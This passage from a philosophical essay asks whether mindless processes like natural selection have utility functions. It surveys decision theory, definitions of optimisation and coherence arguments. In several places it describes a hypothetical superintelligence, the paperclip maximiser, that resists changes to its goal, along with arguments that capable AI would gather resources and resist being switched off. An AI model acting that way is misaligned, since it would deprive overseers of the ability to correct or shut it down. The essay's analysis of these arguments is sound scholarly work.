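# Alien values and indifferent optimisers: can a process without a mind have a utility function?

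## What does it mean to say that a process has values?

A utility function represents what an agent wants by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. Decision theorists and economists developed the idea to describe people and firms, which make choices. Some writers on evolution and artificial intelligence now use the same term for processes in which nobody seems to choose anything, such as natural selection. It is far from obvious that the term means the same thing in both uses, and two cases show why.

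Natural selection is one such process. In *An Alien God* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, asks what sort of designer living things would imply if they had one. Foxes look well made for catching rabbits, which look well made for escaping foxes. No engineer would give a toaster one part that brings current to the coils and another that keeps it away. The human retina is also back to front, with nerves that run out through the light-sensitive layer and leave a blind spot. An engineer would turn it round, but no single mutation can do so, and an animal with a half-turned retina is blind and leaves fewer offspring. Selection works only by making genes that get copied more often more common, so it can't accept a loss now for a gain later. Yudkowsky concludes that if selection were a god, it would be Azathoth, from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, "the blind idiot God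 burbling chaotically at the center of everything". But he also insists that selection is closer to a god than to random noise, because a small, steady correlation between a gene and reproduction adds up over millions of years to eyes and wings.

The other case is imaginary. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Well-meaning programmers might give it this goal by mistake. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal.

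The paperclip maximiser is an agent, meaning a system that chooses its actions for their expected consequences. Its values are alien in that they share little or nothing with human preferences. Natural selection is a natural optimiser. Roughly, this is a process that moves a system from many possible starting states towards a few end states, although nobody designed the process and it contains no mind that represents those end states (the next section defines the term more precisely). Because both are powerful and neither is directed at human interests, it is easy to describe them in the same words.

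### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

A utility function represents an agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* starts from the relation "B is at least as preferable as A", written A ≼ B. If A ≼ B holds and B ≼ A does not, the agent strictly prefers B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between A and B. Together, these comparisons make up the agent's preference ordering. For a finite set of options, a utility function that represents the ordering exists exactly when the agent can compare every pair and the comparisons are transitive, meaning that if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.

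Numbers of this kind record only order, so they can't be used for decisions under risk. Suppose one pair of prizes has utilities 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. If each prize in a pair is equally likely, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 preserves the order of the prizes but raises the second pair's average to 5, which makes it the better gamble. Measuring how much an agent prefers one thing to another requires numbers that represent more than order.

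John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern supplied it in 1944 by looking at preferences over lotteries, in which each outcome comes with a known probability. They asked four things of those preferences:

- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
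- Independence: if A ≼ B, then mixing both with the same third lottery C, in the same proportion, leaves B's mixture at least as preferable as A's.

By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, preferences over lotteries satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … , the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability. The mathematics is not in dispute. In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) formalised the proof of the function's existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

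In the Stanford entry's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. Suppose this happens at 3/4. If we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. We can then work out what the traveller should choose in other cases. A coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 1/2, so the traveller should choose Bangkok instead. If the lottery gives a 9/10 chance of Cardiff, its expected utility is 0.9, so the traveller should choose the lottery.

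The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we score Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5 instead, Bangkok has to get 4. Every new score is four times the old one plus one. The coin toss is now worth 3 against Bangkok's 4, and the better lottery is worth 4.6, so the traveller makes the same choices as before. This is what it means for utility to be unique up to scale and zero point (in textbooks, "up to positive linear transformation"). The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both scales, so that ratio is a fact about the traveller. Bangkok scores four times as much as Amsterdam on the second scale only because of where we put the zero. The theorem therefore gives no way to compare one agent's utilities with another's. Even if natural selection did have a utility function of this kind, that alone would not make it meaningful to ask whether selection "wants"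 surviving genes more than a person wants to live.

The theorem concerns the pattern of the traveller's preferences and does not explain how the traveller arrives at them. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* says that rational decision makers "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility, and need not have the concept. There is also an old disagreement about what preferences are. On the "revealed preference" view popular among economists, they are simply dispositions to choose, so completeness is guaranteed because something always gets chosen. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, and an agent may have no judgement about some pairs of options. The disagreement matters little for a traveller, who has both dispositions and judgements, but a great deal for a process that may have only dispositions.

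Having values also does not guarantee having a utility function. The French economist Maurice Allais showed this in the 1950s with a pair of choices. In the Stanford entry's version, somebody draws one of 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 tickets and $2,400 on the other 66. The second choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33 tickets, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the $2,500 gamble in the second. If the utility of $0 is zero, the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse. No utility function over sums of money can meet both conditions, so these people violate the independence axiom even though they clearly want things.

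### Three senses of having a utility function

A good deal of the argument about minds and optimisers comes from using one phrase for three different claims.

In the *descriptive* sense, a system has a utility function if its behaviour can be represented as maximising one. For a falling stone, the function can be the negative of its height above the ground, which increases until the stone can fall no further. For a thermostat set to 20 degrees, it can be a function that peaks at 20 and drops away on either side, and for a chess program, one that assigns 1 to a win and 0 to a loss. Since a stone passes this test and many sensible people fail it in Allais's experiment, passing it cannot be much evidence of wanting anything.

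In the *predictive* sense, a system has a utility function if assuming one predicts its behaviour better, or more briefly, than describing its mechanism does. This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (a later section takes up attempts to make this formal). In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) recognises that this could make everything count as a rational agent. The lectern in his lecture room could be said to believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and to desire above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but the audience could already predict that without attributing desires to it, so the lectern does not qualify. Nor does the stone, because the law of gravity already gives the time and speed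 of its fall, and attributing a desire for low places to it adds nothing.

Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move from the voltages in its chips. But someone who assumes that the program is trying to win can immediately rule out most of the legal moves, since only a handful are worth considering in a typical position.

The thermostat falls in between. Dennett says that describing it as having a goal helps people who do not know how it works, but that an engineer can do without this description. Jonathan Bennett suggests a reason in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by many sights and smells. Saying that it is after food shows what these episodes have in common, which no physiological description is likely to do. An ordinary thermostat has only one sensor and one switch, so a mechanical description unifies its behaviour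 as well as saying what it wants would.

Whether assuming a goal picks out a pattern in a system's behaviour seems to be a fact about the system, even if only limited observers need to rely on that assumption. This is a reply to the worry that, if the predictive sense depends on what an observer finds practical, a clever enough observer could make anyone's utility function disappear. Dennett considers Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street and so have no need to think of stockbrokers as wanting anything. He argues that they would miss something real. A broker could order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of finger and voice, all with the same effect on the market. Only someone who sees those movements as ways of placing the order can see what they share. Whether there is such a pattern is a matter of degree, though, and for a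 borderline case like the thermostat the most precise answer may be "a little".

In the *mechanistic* sense, a system has a utility function if it contains a representation of an objective and uses that representation to select what it does. A conventional chess program contains code that scores positions. The program looks some moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and plays towards the best one. A programmer can find that code and reverse the sign of the scores, and the program will then play just as skilfully to reach bad positions. A stone contains nothing like this. The thermostat comes closer, because it compares a setting with a sensor reading, but it weighs no alternatives. As Dennett points out, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it differently, so there is little reason to say that its setting is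 about warmth.

These senses are easy to confuse because the claims sound alike. In *God's Utility Function* (1995), the biologist Richard Dawkins defines a utility function as "that which is maximized", without mentioning anyone's preferences. He uses reverse engineering, which means supposing that an object has a purpose and asking which purpose would best explain its construction. A cheetah looks designed to kill gazelles, and a gazelle looks designed to starve cheetahs, but Dawkins argues that one function, the survival of DNA, accounts for both. His claim is in the descriptive sense, with some predictive ambition, and he doesn't present it as anything more. Tim Tyler asked the same question in a video and reached what he calls a totally different answer. People who disagree about what a chess program is maximising can read its code, but it is much less clear what would settle the disagreement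 between Dawkins and Tyler.

Confusing the two senses leads to bad arguments when a conclusion that needs the mechanistic sense rests on evidence for the descriptive one. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence will not willingly change its top goal. If it wants X and sees that coming to want Y would make X less likely, the change is a bad idea by its present standard. He limits the argument to a system with a "definite, declarative goal-structure", and allows that it may not apply to human beings, who might have no top goal at all. Natural selection can be described as maximising the survival of DNA, but it does not follow that selection will protect that goal, because Bostrom's argument requires something that can examine a proposed change and score it. It is an equally poor argument to say that selection has no direction worth predicting because it has no mind, since this would rule out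 the method Dawkins used to make sense of the cheetah.

### Two kinds of indifference

Both of the opening cases invite the word "indifferent", and here too one word covers two conditions.

In decision theory, an agent is indifferent between two outcomes when its utility function scores them equally. Suppose the paperclip maximiser's utility function counts only paperclips. A future with a million paperclips and eight billion living people scores one million, and so does a future with a million paperclips and no people, so the machine is indifferent between them. If the future without people had one more paperclip, the machine would strictly prefer it. Its treatment of people therefore depends only on how they help or hinder the making of paperclips.

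A process that prefers nothing has no point of view from which either of two futures could be at least as good as the other. Formally, completeness fails for every pair of outcomes, whereas the paperclip maximiser satisfies it. An observer can still write down a ranking that fits the process's behaviour, as the descriptive sense allows, but the observer is then the one comparing outcomes. Dawkins writes that genes "don't care about suffering, because they don't care about anything". A gene that tranquillised gazelles just before the fatal bite would spread only if it improved its own chances of reaching later generations, and it is hard to see how it could.

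Natural selection differs from a paperclip maximiser in that nobody can bargain with it. Old elephants starve once their last set of teeth has worn out. They will have no more young, so a quick and painless death would make no difference to reproduction. Yudkowsky remarks that anyone asking a fellow human for so small a favour would be in a strong bargaining position, but in this case "There's no one to argue with." An offer of more paperclips in return for sparing somebody could affect the paperclip maximiser's decision, though it might take the paperclips and break its word. Bostrom makes a similar distinction when he excludes corporations and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence. They achieve things that no individual could, but they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

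The question "does evolution want anything?" therefore has to be made more precise. Some processes, such as natural selection, a market or a training algorithm, have no mind but reliably push the world towards some outcomes and away from others. Is there a function that such a process maximises? If there is, does the process have it only in the sense in which a stone has one, or does assuming it help predict things that would be hard to work out from the mechanism alone? Does anything in the process represent the function and use it to select? Which of these would have to be true before we could reasonably expect the process to behave as Bostrom expects his machine to, finding another way when someone blocks the first and resisting being changed?

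## When does a process count as optimising?

Attempts to define optimisation often start from improbability. Shuffled letters hardly ever make a play, so when a play turns up we suspect that something was pushing towards it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, turned this suspicion into a number. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes by preference and a way of measuring how large any set of outcomes is. If there are finitely many outcomes, counting them will do. We then find what share of all the outcomes rank at least as high as the one that occurred:

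optimisation power in bits = −log₂ (share of outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one)

If 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one a process reaches, the optimisation power is 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each extra bit halves that share. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a process reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, which gives 2 bits. A one-in-a-million result gives 19.9 bits.

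### A measure that needs a preference ordering

The formula takes the ranking as given. Suppose we toss ten coins. Any particular sequence of heads and tails has a 1 in 1,024 chance. If we see the result and then treat that sequence as the coins' goal, we rank it first and credit them with 10 bits. If we rank it last, all 1,024 sequences are at least as good, and the same toss gets 0 bits.

The same goes for natural selection. If we rank genomes by how well they get themselves copied, living things score an enormous number of bits. If we rank them by how little their bearers suffer, the score is probably much lower. Yudkowsky credits natural selection with an "implicit preference" for better replicators in *Optimization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong that he last edited in May 2026. Ranking genomes by replication may be the most useful choice, but an observer has to make that choice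 before calculating the score. We therefore can't use the measure to decide whether a mindless process has a preference ordering.

Yudkowsky anticipated the problem with the coins. He argued in 2008 that attributing a goal to something has to shorten our description of what happens. Specifying which of 1,024 sequences the coins wanted takes 10 bits, as many as reporting the sequence itself, so the goal saves nothing and adds the hypothesis that coins want things. "She is trying to win", by contrast, is short and helps to predict a chess player's results in game after game. He adds that there must be no better description that avoids talk of optimisation, a test that Dennett's lectern fails.

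This is the predictive sense of having a utility function, and Yudkowsky accepts that it depends on what the observer can work out. The 2026 page contrasts the chess program Stockfish, whose victory is easier to predict than its next move, with a ball rolling down a complicated mountain. To predict where the ball will end up, it is better to follow the local slope until we find the pit where it gets stuck. We would get the wrong answer if we assumed that the ball seeks the foot of the mountain.

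A high score is not always evidence of an optimiser, either. A commenter on the 2008 post imagines knowing that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 tries. Another commenter objects that the measure ignores the number of attempts. A process that tries a trillion options and keeps the best gets the same score as one that finds the same option immediately. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a wiki page by a group that researches the theory of agents, partly deals with this by reserving "power" for optimisation per unit of time, as in physics.

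### The bottle cap and the liver

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) discusses two counterexamples from the AI researcher Daniel Filan, one of which is a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in one small region, when it could otherwise spill or evaporate and end up almost anywhere. If making an unlikely outcome much more likely were enough for optimising, the cap would be optimising for water in the bottle. Yudkowsky's extra condition rules this out, because we can describe the cap completely as a rigid object of a certain shape.

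The other counterexample is a human liver, which has no such short description. A person without a working liver will soon stop earning money, so the liver makes a high bank balance far more likely. But it is absurd to say the liver is working to make money. A part can be complicated, hard to predict and necessary for an unlikely outcome without having that outcome as its target.

One way to exclude bottle caps and livers is to look at the algorithm a system runs, whatever its behaviour happens to maximise. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. A liver doesn't qualify because it does not search for ways to enrich its owner.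 A bottle cap doesn't qualify because it runs no algorithm. Its designer was the optimiser, since the designer searched through possible objects for one that would hold water in.

This is a narrow version of the mechanistic sense because it also requires search. A thermostat doesn't count, because it acts on a target temperature without searching. Nor does a plant, which grows towards light and water by following what Hubinger and colleagues describe as heuristics that evolution selected in advance. They assume that internal search is what gives a system a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

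It is also unclear whether natural selection counts as an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as one whose objective is, to a first approximation, genetic fitness, but they warn that the comparison will not survive close scrutiny. The problem seems to be the requirement that an optimiser "explicitly represents" its objective. A programmer writes the objective of a training algorithm into its code. Selection does try out variants, which is a kind of search, but some variants simply leave more copies than others, and no organism or place in nature holds a fitness score that is used to choose between them.

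### Basins, targets and disturbances

Flint's own definition describes how the state of a whole physical system, including whatever drives the changes in it, develops over time. An optimising system tends to move from a larger set of starting states, the *basin of attraction*, to a small set of end states, the *target set*. It must also keep heading for the same target set when it is disturbed on the way. The definition requires neither a preference ordering nor an internal objective.

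One of Flint's examples is a group of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day. The basin contains all arrangements with living builders and usable materials, and the target set contains those in which a house matches the blueprint. If someone scrambled the chamber's contents thoroughly enough, no builders would be left and no house would be built.

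His main example is a short program that computes the square root of 2 by finding the x that minimises (x² − 2)². Starting from x = 1, it calculates the slope of this function, 4x(x² − 2), and moves x downhill by a thousandth of the slope. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The program repeats this until the slope is practically zero, at about x = 1.41421.

Suppose someone uses a debugger to change the estimate to 3 while the program is running. The slope is now 4 × 3 × 7 = 84, so the next estimate is 3 − 0.084 = 2.916. The one after that is about 2.84, and the estimates continue down towards 1.41421. If the program has time to converge fully, it gives the same answer it would have given without the interference. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed a central variable halfway through.

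Flint includes every number the computer can store in the basin, which is too many. If the program starts at exactly 0, the slope is zero, so it stops there with the wrong answer. From −1 it goes to the negative root. From 30 it jumps to about −78, then to about 1,800, and never settles. It is sure to find the positive root only if it starts between 0 and about 15.9. This doesn't undermine the definition, since Flint says that every basin has an edge, but we have to work out where the edge is.

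A ball in a valley also qualifies. The basin is the valley and the target is the bottom, and a push changes only the ball's route. But many other disturbances would keep it from reaching the bottom. If we turn the ball into a cube, it will stay where it is, and if we build a barrier across the slope, the ball will stop behind it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, so the ball and robot together can overcome many more obstacles. Flint places the ball and the robot on one continuous scale from weaker to stronger optimisation.

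A tree grows from a seed towards its full size. If someone cuts off a branch, the tree's final shape changes, but it still grows towards full size. It can sprout a new trunk after someone cuts it down at the base. Its target set therefore contains many shapes of full-grown tree, although these are a tiny share of the ways the same atoms could be arranged.

Three of Flint's examples do not count as optimising. If we nudge a satellite, it stays in its new orbit instead of tending to return to the old one. If we move one billiard ball while the others are still bouncing, they all come to rest in different places. Water outside a bottle does not move back in, so the bottle cap's basin is no larger than its target set. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether a person's liver is the part that does the optimising, just as it would be to ask whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The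 optimising system is the person together with the economy, which tends towards a higher bank balance.

The billiard balls are a harder case than Flint allows. They come to rest in different places, but friction brings them to rest wherever we move them, and the states in which every ball is still are a tiny fraction of their possible states. If the target set is "all balls at rest", the billiard table qualifies for the same reason as the ball in the valley. A satellite in a low orbit also qualifies if the target is the ground, because air resistance gradually lowers it. Flint's definition needs no preference ordering, but somebody still has to choose the target set, and whether a process counts as optimising can depend on that choice.

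### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimising systems in three respects. *Robustness* is the range and size of the disturbances that a system can absorb. *Duality* is the extent to which we can tell the engine of optimisation apart from the object that it optimises. The robot is clearly the engine and the ball is the object. Such systems often tolerate disturbances to the object but not to the engine. The robot can cope if we move the ball almost anywhere, but a cut wire may disable the robot. In a tree we can't separate the two. Even its DNA isn't a separate engine, because every cell has a copy, and a copy does nothing without the rest of the cell and the tree.

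*Retargetability* measures how small a change can make a system pursue a different target equally well. Reversing one sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley. No microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different place. Flint puts the tree in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells.

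Retargetability does not require a mind. If we change a 2 to a 3 in the line of the square-root program that works out the slope, it will find the square root of 3 just as reliably. (Changing the line that works out the objective would have no effect, because the program calculates that value on every pass and never uses it.)

Flint doesn't rate natural selection in these respects, but one can ask his questions about it. If its target set is the populations whose members reproduce well in their surroundings, the process is quite robust. When a disease kills most of the rabbits, selection continues among the survivors until none are left. Selection is much less robust if the target is a particular kind of animal, since there is little reason to expect a fresh start to produce rabbits again. The first target also moves, because faster foxes change what makes a rabbit good at surviving. A later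 section covers the mathematical question of whether selection reliably approaches such a target even in constant surroundings.

Natural selection in the wild has low duality, meaning that the engine doing the optimising is hard to separate from the object being optimised. When a breeder chooses which dogs will have puppies, the breeder is the engine and the dogs are the object. In the wild, foxes and rabbits exert selection on each other, so both are part of the engine and part of the object.

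Retargetability depends on what we count as the target. A colder climate or a new predator can redirect selection towards thicker fur or longer legs, though neither is a microscopic change. But no such change will make selection favour genes that get copied less, because "what gets copied becomes more common" is not an instruction that we could edit. A training algorithm also has no mind, but a developer can reverse its target by changing one sign in its code. Two mindless optimisers can therefore differ in retargetability about as much as a ball and a robot do.

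### Is the definition too generous?

To say that a target set is smaller than its basin, we need a way to measure the size of a set of states. Counting doesn't work when there are infinitely many states, since the lower half of a valley contains as many points as the whole valley. Flint relies on such a measure when he says that the universe as a whole is at best an extremely weak optimising system. It tends towards maximum disorder, but almost all of its possible states are already close to that. Yudkowsky's calculation also needs a measure. With one, we can state how much smaller the target set is instead of deciding how much smaller is small enough. A target set 1/1,024 the size of its basin represents 10 bits of optimisation, though the number depends on which measure we choose.

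Flint asks for a closed system, but the microscopic laws of physics are reversible, so two different exact states can never turn into the same one. Daniel C concludes in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) that only part of a closed system can converge on a target, and the rest must absorb the differences between the starting states. The ball settles at the bottom because friction turns its motion into heat, and the tiny movements of the ground still differ depending on where the ball started. An agent can instead store the differences in its memory, or use information it already has about the thing it is rearranging. So when we say that a system converges, we are ignoring some of its details.

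Daniel C hopes to reduce this dependence on the observer by measuring the disorder of a state as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. This length hardly depends on anyone's beliefs, although it depends a little on the choice of computer. We might use it to measure objectively how far a process has concentrated things, but we could not use it to identify which concentrated state was the target.

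The definition may also be too strict, because it excludes some programs that most people would call optimisation algorithms. To minimise x² − 6x + 10, a program can set the derivative, 2x − 6, equal to zero and solve for x = 3. It produces no series of estimates that we could disturb. The computer does pass through a series of physical states, so a defender of Flint can argue that it has a starting state, but if we corrupt a number in the middle of the calculation, the answer will be wrong. The program therefore lacks the robustness that the definition requires. Hubinger and colleagues would have to exclude it too, because it does not search.

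The opposite complaint is more common. A review published with Flint's essay points out that he has essentially redefined the attractor, a standard idea in the mathematics of changing systems. An attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from anywhere nearby. (Such a system often has a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises as the system runs. The next section discusses these functions.) The reviewer adds that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a system that is still in the basin after a disturbance will by definition head for the target. If every attractor counts, then a ball rolling to the bottom of a ditch is optimising. *Defining optimization*, another page on Dovetail's wiki, accepts this consequence and says that the more interesting optimisers are agents.

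The reviewer thinks Flint leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. The reviewer argues that if we talk only about optimisation, the risks from AI end up in the same category as pandemics, since bacteria optimise for infection, and runaway global warming, even though these problems need very different solutions. This seems right as a warning about what follows from the definition, but it is not a reason to give the definition up, since Flint presents agents as a small subset of optimising systems. The broad category is useful for asking about natural selection because membership doesn't depend on having a mind, but for the same reason membership implies very little about a process.

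### Bacteria, bubbles and missiles

Critics of the idea sometimes compare a bacterium with a bubble in boiling water. Both wobble about and grow. The bacterium moves towards higher concentrations of sugar and divides, while the bubble moves towards the surface and sometimes splits. An observer who tracked only their positions and sizes could describe both as optimising, the bacterium for sugar and the bubble for height.

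One reply is that the bacterium keeps sampling its surroundings. Its internal chemistry changes with the concentration of sugar, and those changes affect how it moves next. Nothing in the bubble stands for height or pressure in this way, and the water simply pushes it up. The bacterium can also find food in a wide variety of surroundings, while the bubble exists only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures. This is a good reply, but it relies mainly on what happens inside the bacterium, which is excluded from a definition based only on where systems end up.

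The bacterium doesn't meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition either, unless we call its wobbling an internal search. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) suggests that "optimisation" covers two things. In *selection*, a process tries options, gets feedback on how good each one is, and needs only its final choice to be good. For example, a program can test thousands of bridge designs in simulation, and it does no damage if most of them collapse. In *control*, a system gets one attempt, and every step affects what it can do later. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which corrects its single path as signals arrive from its sensors.

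The distinction affects how objectively we can measure optimisation. For the bridge program, the space of options and the scoring function are explicit, so the number of bits is fairly objective. The missile takes only one path, so to say how unlikely its hit was, we have to decide which other paths were possible and what it would have done without guidance. We may also have to infer its objective.

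Demski orders some familiar objects from a bottle cap to a chess program. The bottle cap can't sense or move anything. A thermostat corrects one quantity. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat whose target isn't written down in any one place. A guided missile may use a simple model to track its target, but it probably steers by fixed formulas rather than by comparing plans. A chess program controls a game by searching through possible moves, so it is a controller with a selection process inside. Only the chess program is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Demski thinks that things become "agent-like" somewhere before that point. He claims that a system could steer powerfully towards a bad outcome without satisfying the definition, though he doesn't claim that the definition is wrong.

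Natural selection is an obvious example of a selection process, but it fits the description badly. A search program can discard bad designs without consequence, whereas evolution tests its variants through their actual lives and deaths. Demski's best attempt at a precise distinction between selection and control defines selection as optimisation where only the end result matters, and he gives evolution as a counterexample. Selection is also supposed to leave the quality of the remaining options unchanged, but each new kind of fox changes which rabbits do well. Demski says he is still somewhat confused about the distinction, and suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

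### The state of the definition in 2026

*Defining optimization* notes that no definition has won general acceptance and that people tend to feel they know an optimising system when they see one. Dovetail's own definition counts a system as optimising if its state moves up a given ordering. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* now describes optimisation as "a viewpoint we take on a process", which abandons a purely physical test.

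*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) precisely defines an optimiser as a mathematical function that takes an amount of optimising power, a target function that assigns a value to each state of the world, and an initial probability distribution over those states, and returns a new distribution. With zero power, the distribution doesn't change. More power never lowers the expected value of the target function, and as power grows without limit, the probability concentrates on the states with the highest values. With this definition, we can prove results about what happens when the target function is slightly wrong. But the target function is one of the inputs, just as the preference ordering was in 2008, so we can't use the definition to find out whether a given process has a target.

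Looking inside a system may not settle what it is optimising for. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural and mechanistic tests share the problem of distinguishing a goal from a more detailed version of it. If we have only seen a robot bring the ball to the bottom of the valley before noon, everything we have seen it do fits both the goal "ball at the bottom" and the goal "ball at the bottom before noon".

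## Can every process be given a utility function?

Every process has a utility function if the function may depend on anything we like. Call the full sequence of what a system does and what happens to it a *history*, and suppose we know what the system would do at each point of every possible history. We give utility 1 to each history in which the system always does what it would in fact do, and 0 to all the others. Whatever its surroundings do, the system is certain to produce a history with utility 1, so its actual behaviour maximises expected utility. If it had a 10% chance of behaving differently at some point, its expected utility would be 0.9.

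A rock can be given such a utility function, which assigns 1 to histories in which the rock lies still until somebody kicks it and then moves as rocks do, and 0 to all others. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew attention to the construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), though he notes that others had already used it. His version gives a point for every step at which the system does what it would in fact do, and this can fail. For example, a machine might switch itself off at once, but be built so that it would hum for a hundred steps if it ever failed to. Switching off earns one point and staying on earns a hundred, so the machine doesn't maximise its points. Giving a single score of 1 or 0 to the whole history avoids this problem.

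One of Shah's examples is a robot whose motors follow a random number generator. We can write a utility function for it after seeing how it twitches. If the robot breaks down on Tuesday, we give utility 1 to breaking down on Tuesday. A machine that valued twitching would look after its motors, and might seek spare parts and a secure power supply. The robot does none of this, although the two might have moved in the same way until Tuesday.

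A utility function over histories can also fit the choices of the people who violated the independence axiom in Allais's experiment, though no utility function over sums of money can. "Getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400" is a different history from "getting nothing when no prize was certain", and if the first has a low enough utility, both of their choices maximise expected utility. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats whole histories as outcomes in this way, and notes that any complete and transitive preferences over a countable set of them have a utility function. To construct one, we number the histories and give each a score of ½ if it beats number 1, plus ¼ if it beats number 2, plus ⅛ if it beats number 3, and so on. A better history beats everything that a worse one beats, and the worse one as well, so it scores higher.

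### What coherence arguments were meant to prove

The construction matters because of *coherence arguments*, which are meant to show that a capable agent will maximise expected utility because anything else is wasteful. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. Philosophers call this a money pump. A very capable machine would presumably not lose money this way. Some writers on AI concluded that it would maximise expected utility, and would therefore pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

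Shah objects that the last step can't follow, since a rock also maximises expected utility. He adds that in a world without chance, the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require little more than transitive preferences, and it would be odd if transitivity alone made a machine dangerous. He does expect people to build machines that pursue goals, but that is a prediction about people, which no theorem about preferences establishes.

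Most of the replies accept the construction. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument "technically sound" but says it misses an important connection between coherence and pursuing goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah, arguing that coherence arguments still give some reason to expect goals.

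Selection could supply the missing connection. An animal that runs in circles burns energy it could use to breed, and a training algorithm that grades a program on its results will penalise the same habit. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that competition may, over time, favour agents that are well modelled as maximising an objective, even if nobody designed them that way. It also warns that the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power. This is a better argument than the one Shah attacked, but it depends on what the competition rewards. If a trainer rewarded running in circles, the resulting machine would run in circles, and its preferences over histories could satisfy every axiom.

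### Restrictions that give the claim content

We can make the claim meaningful by letting utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment. The fruit-swapper then has no utility function, because holding an apple is the same state before and after the three swaps. This restriction also rules out some reasonable preferences. Most athletes care whether they won a medal or stole it, though the medal on the shelf looks the same either way. And if a "state" includes every memory, receipt and footprint, it may record the whole history, in which case the trivial function is allowed again. The restriction rules anything out only if we describe states coarsely enough to omit such records.

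We can also require the same function to fit a system's behaviour in different environments, but this rules nothing out unless we restrict what counts as an outcome. Suppose a machine always turns left at a fork. In one maze the left branch leads to food and the right branch to an electric shock, and in another the two are swapped. A utility function over food and shocks would have to rank food higher to fit the first maze and shocks higher to fit the second, so no single ranking fits both. If turning left also counts as an outcome, however, the function "1 for always turning left" fits the machine in every maze. The trivial function likewise fits any system in every environment, because we built it from what the system would do in any situation.

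A further possibility is to require the function to be simpler than the behaviour it explains, which is the condition Yudkowsky used to deny that tossed coins have a goal. The trivial function fails, because it contains a complete description of the behaviour. The left-turning machine fails too, since "it turns left" is at least as short as "it values turning left". This brings us back to the predictive sense of having a utility function. (A later section covers attempts to infer goals from behaviour in this way.)

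### Downhill and round in circles

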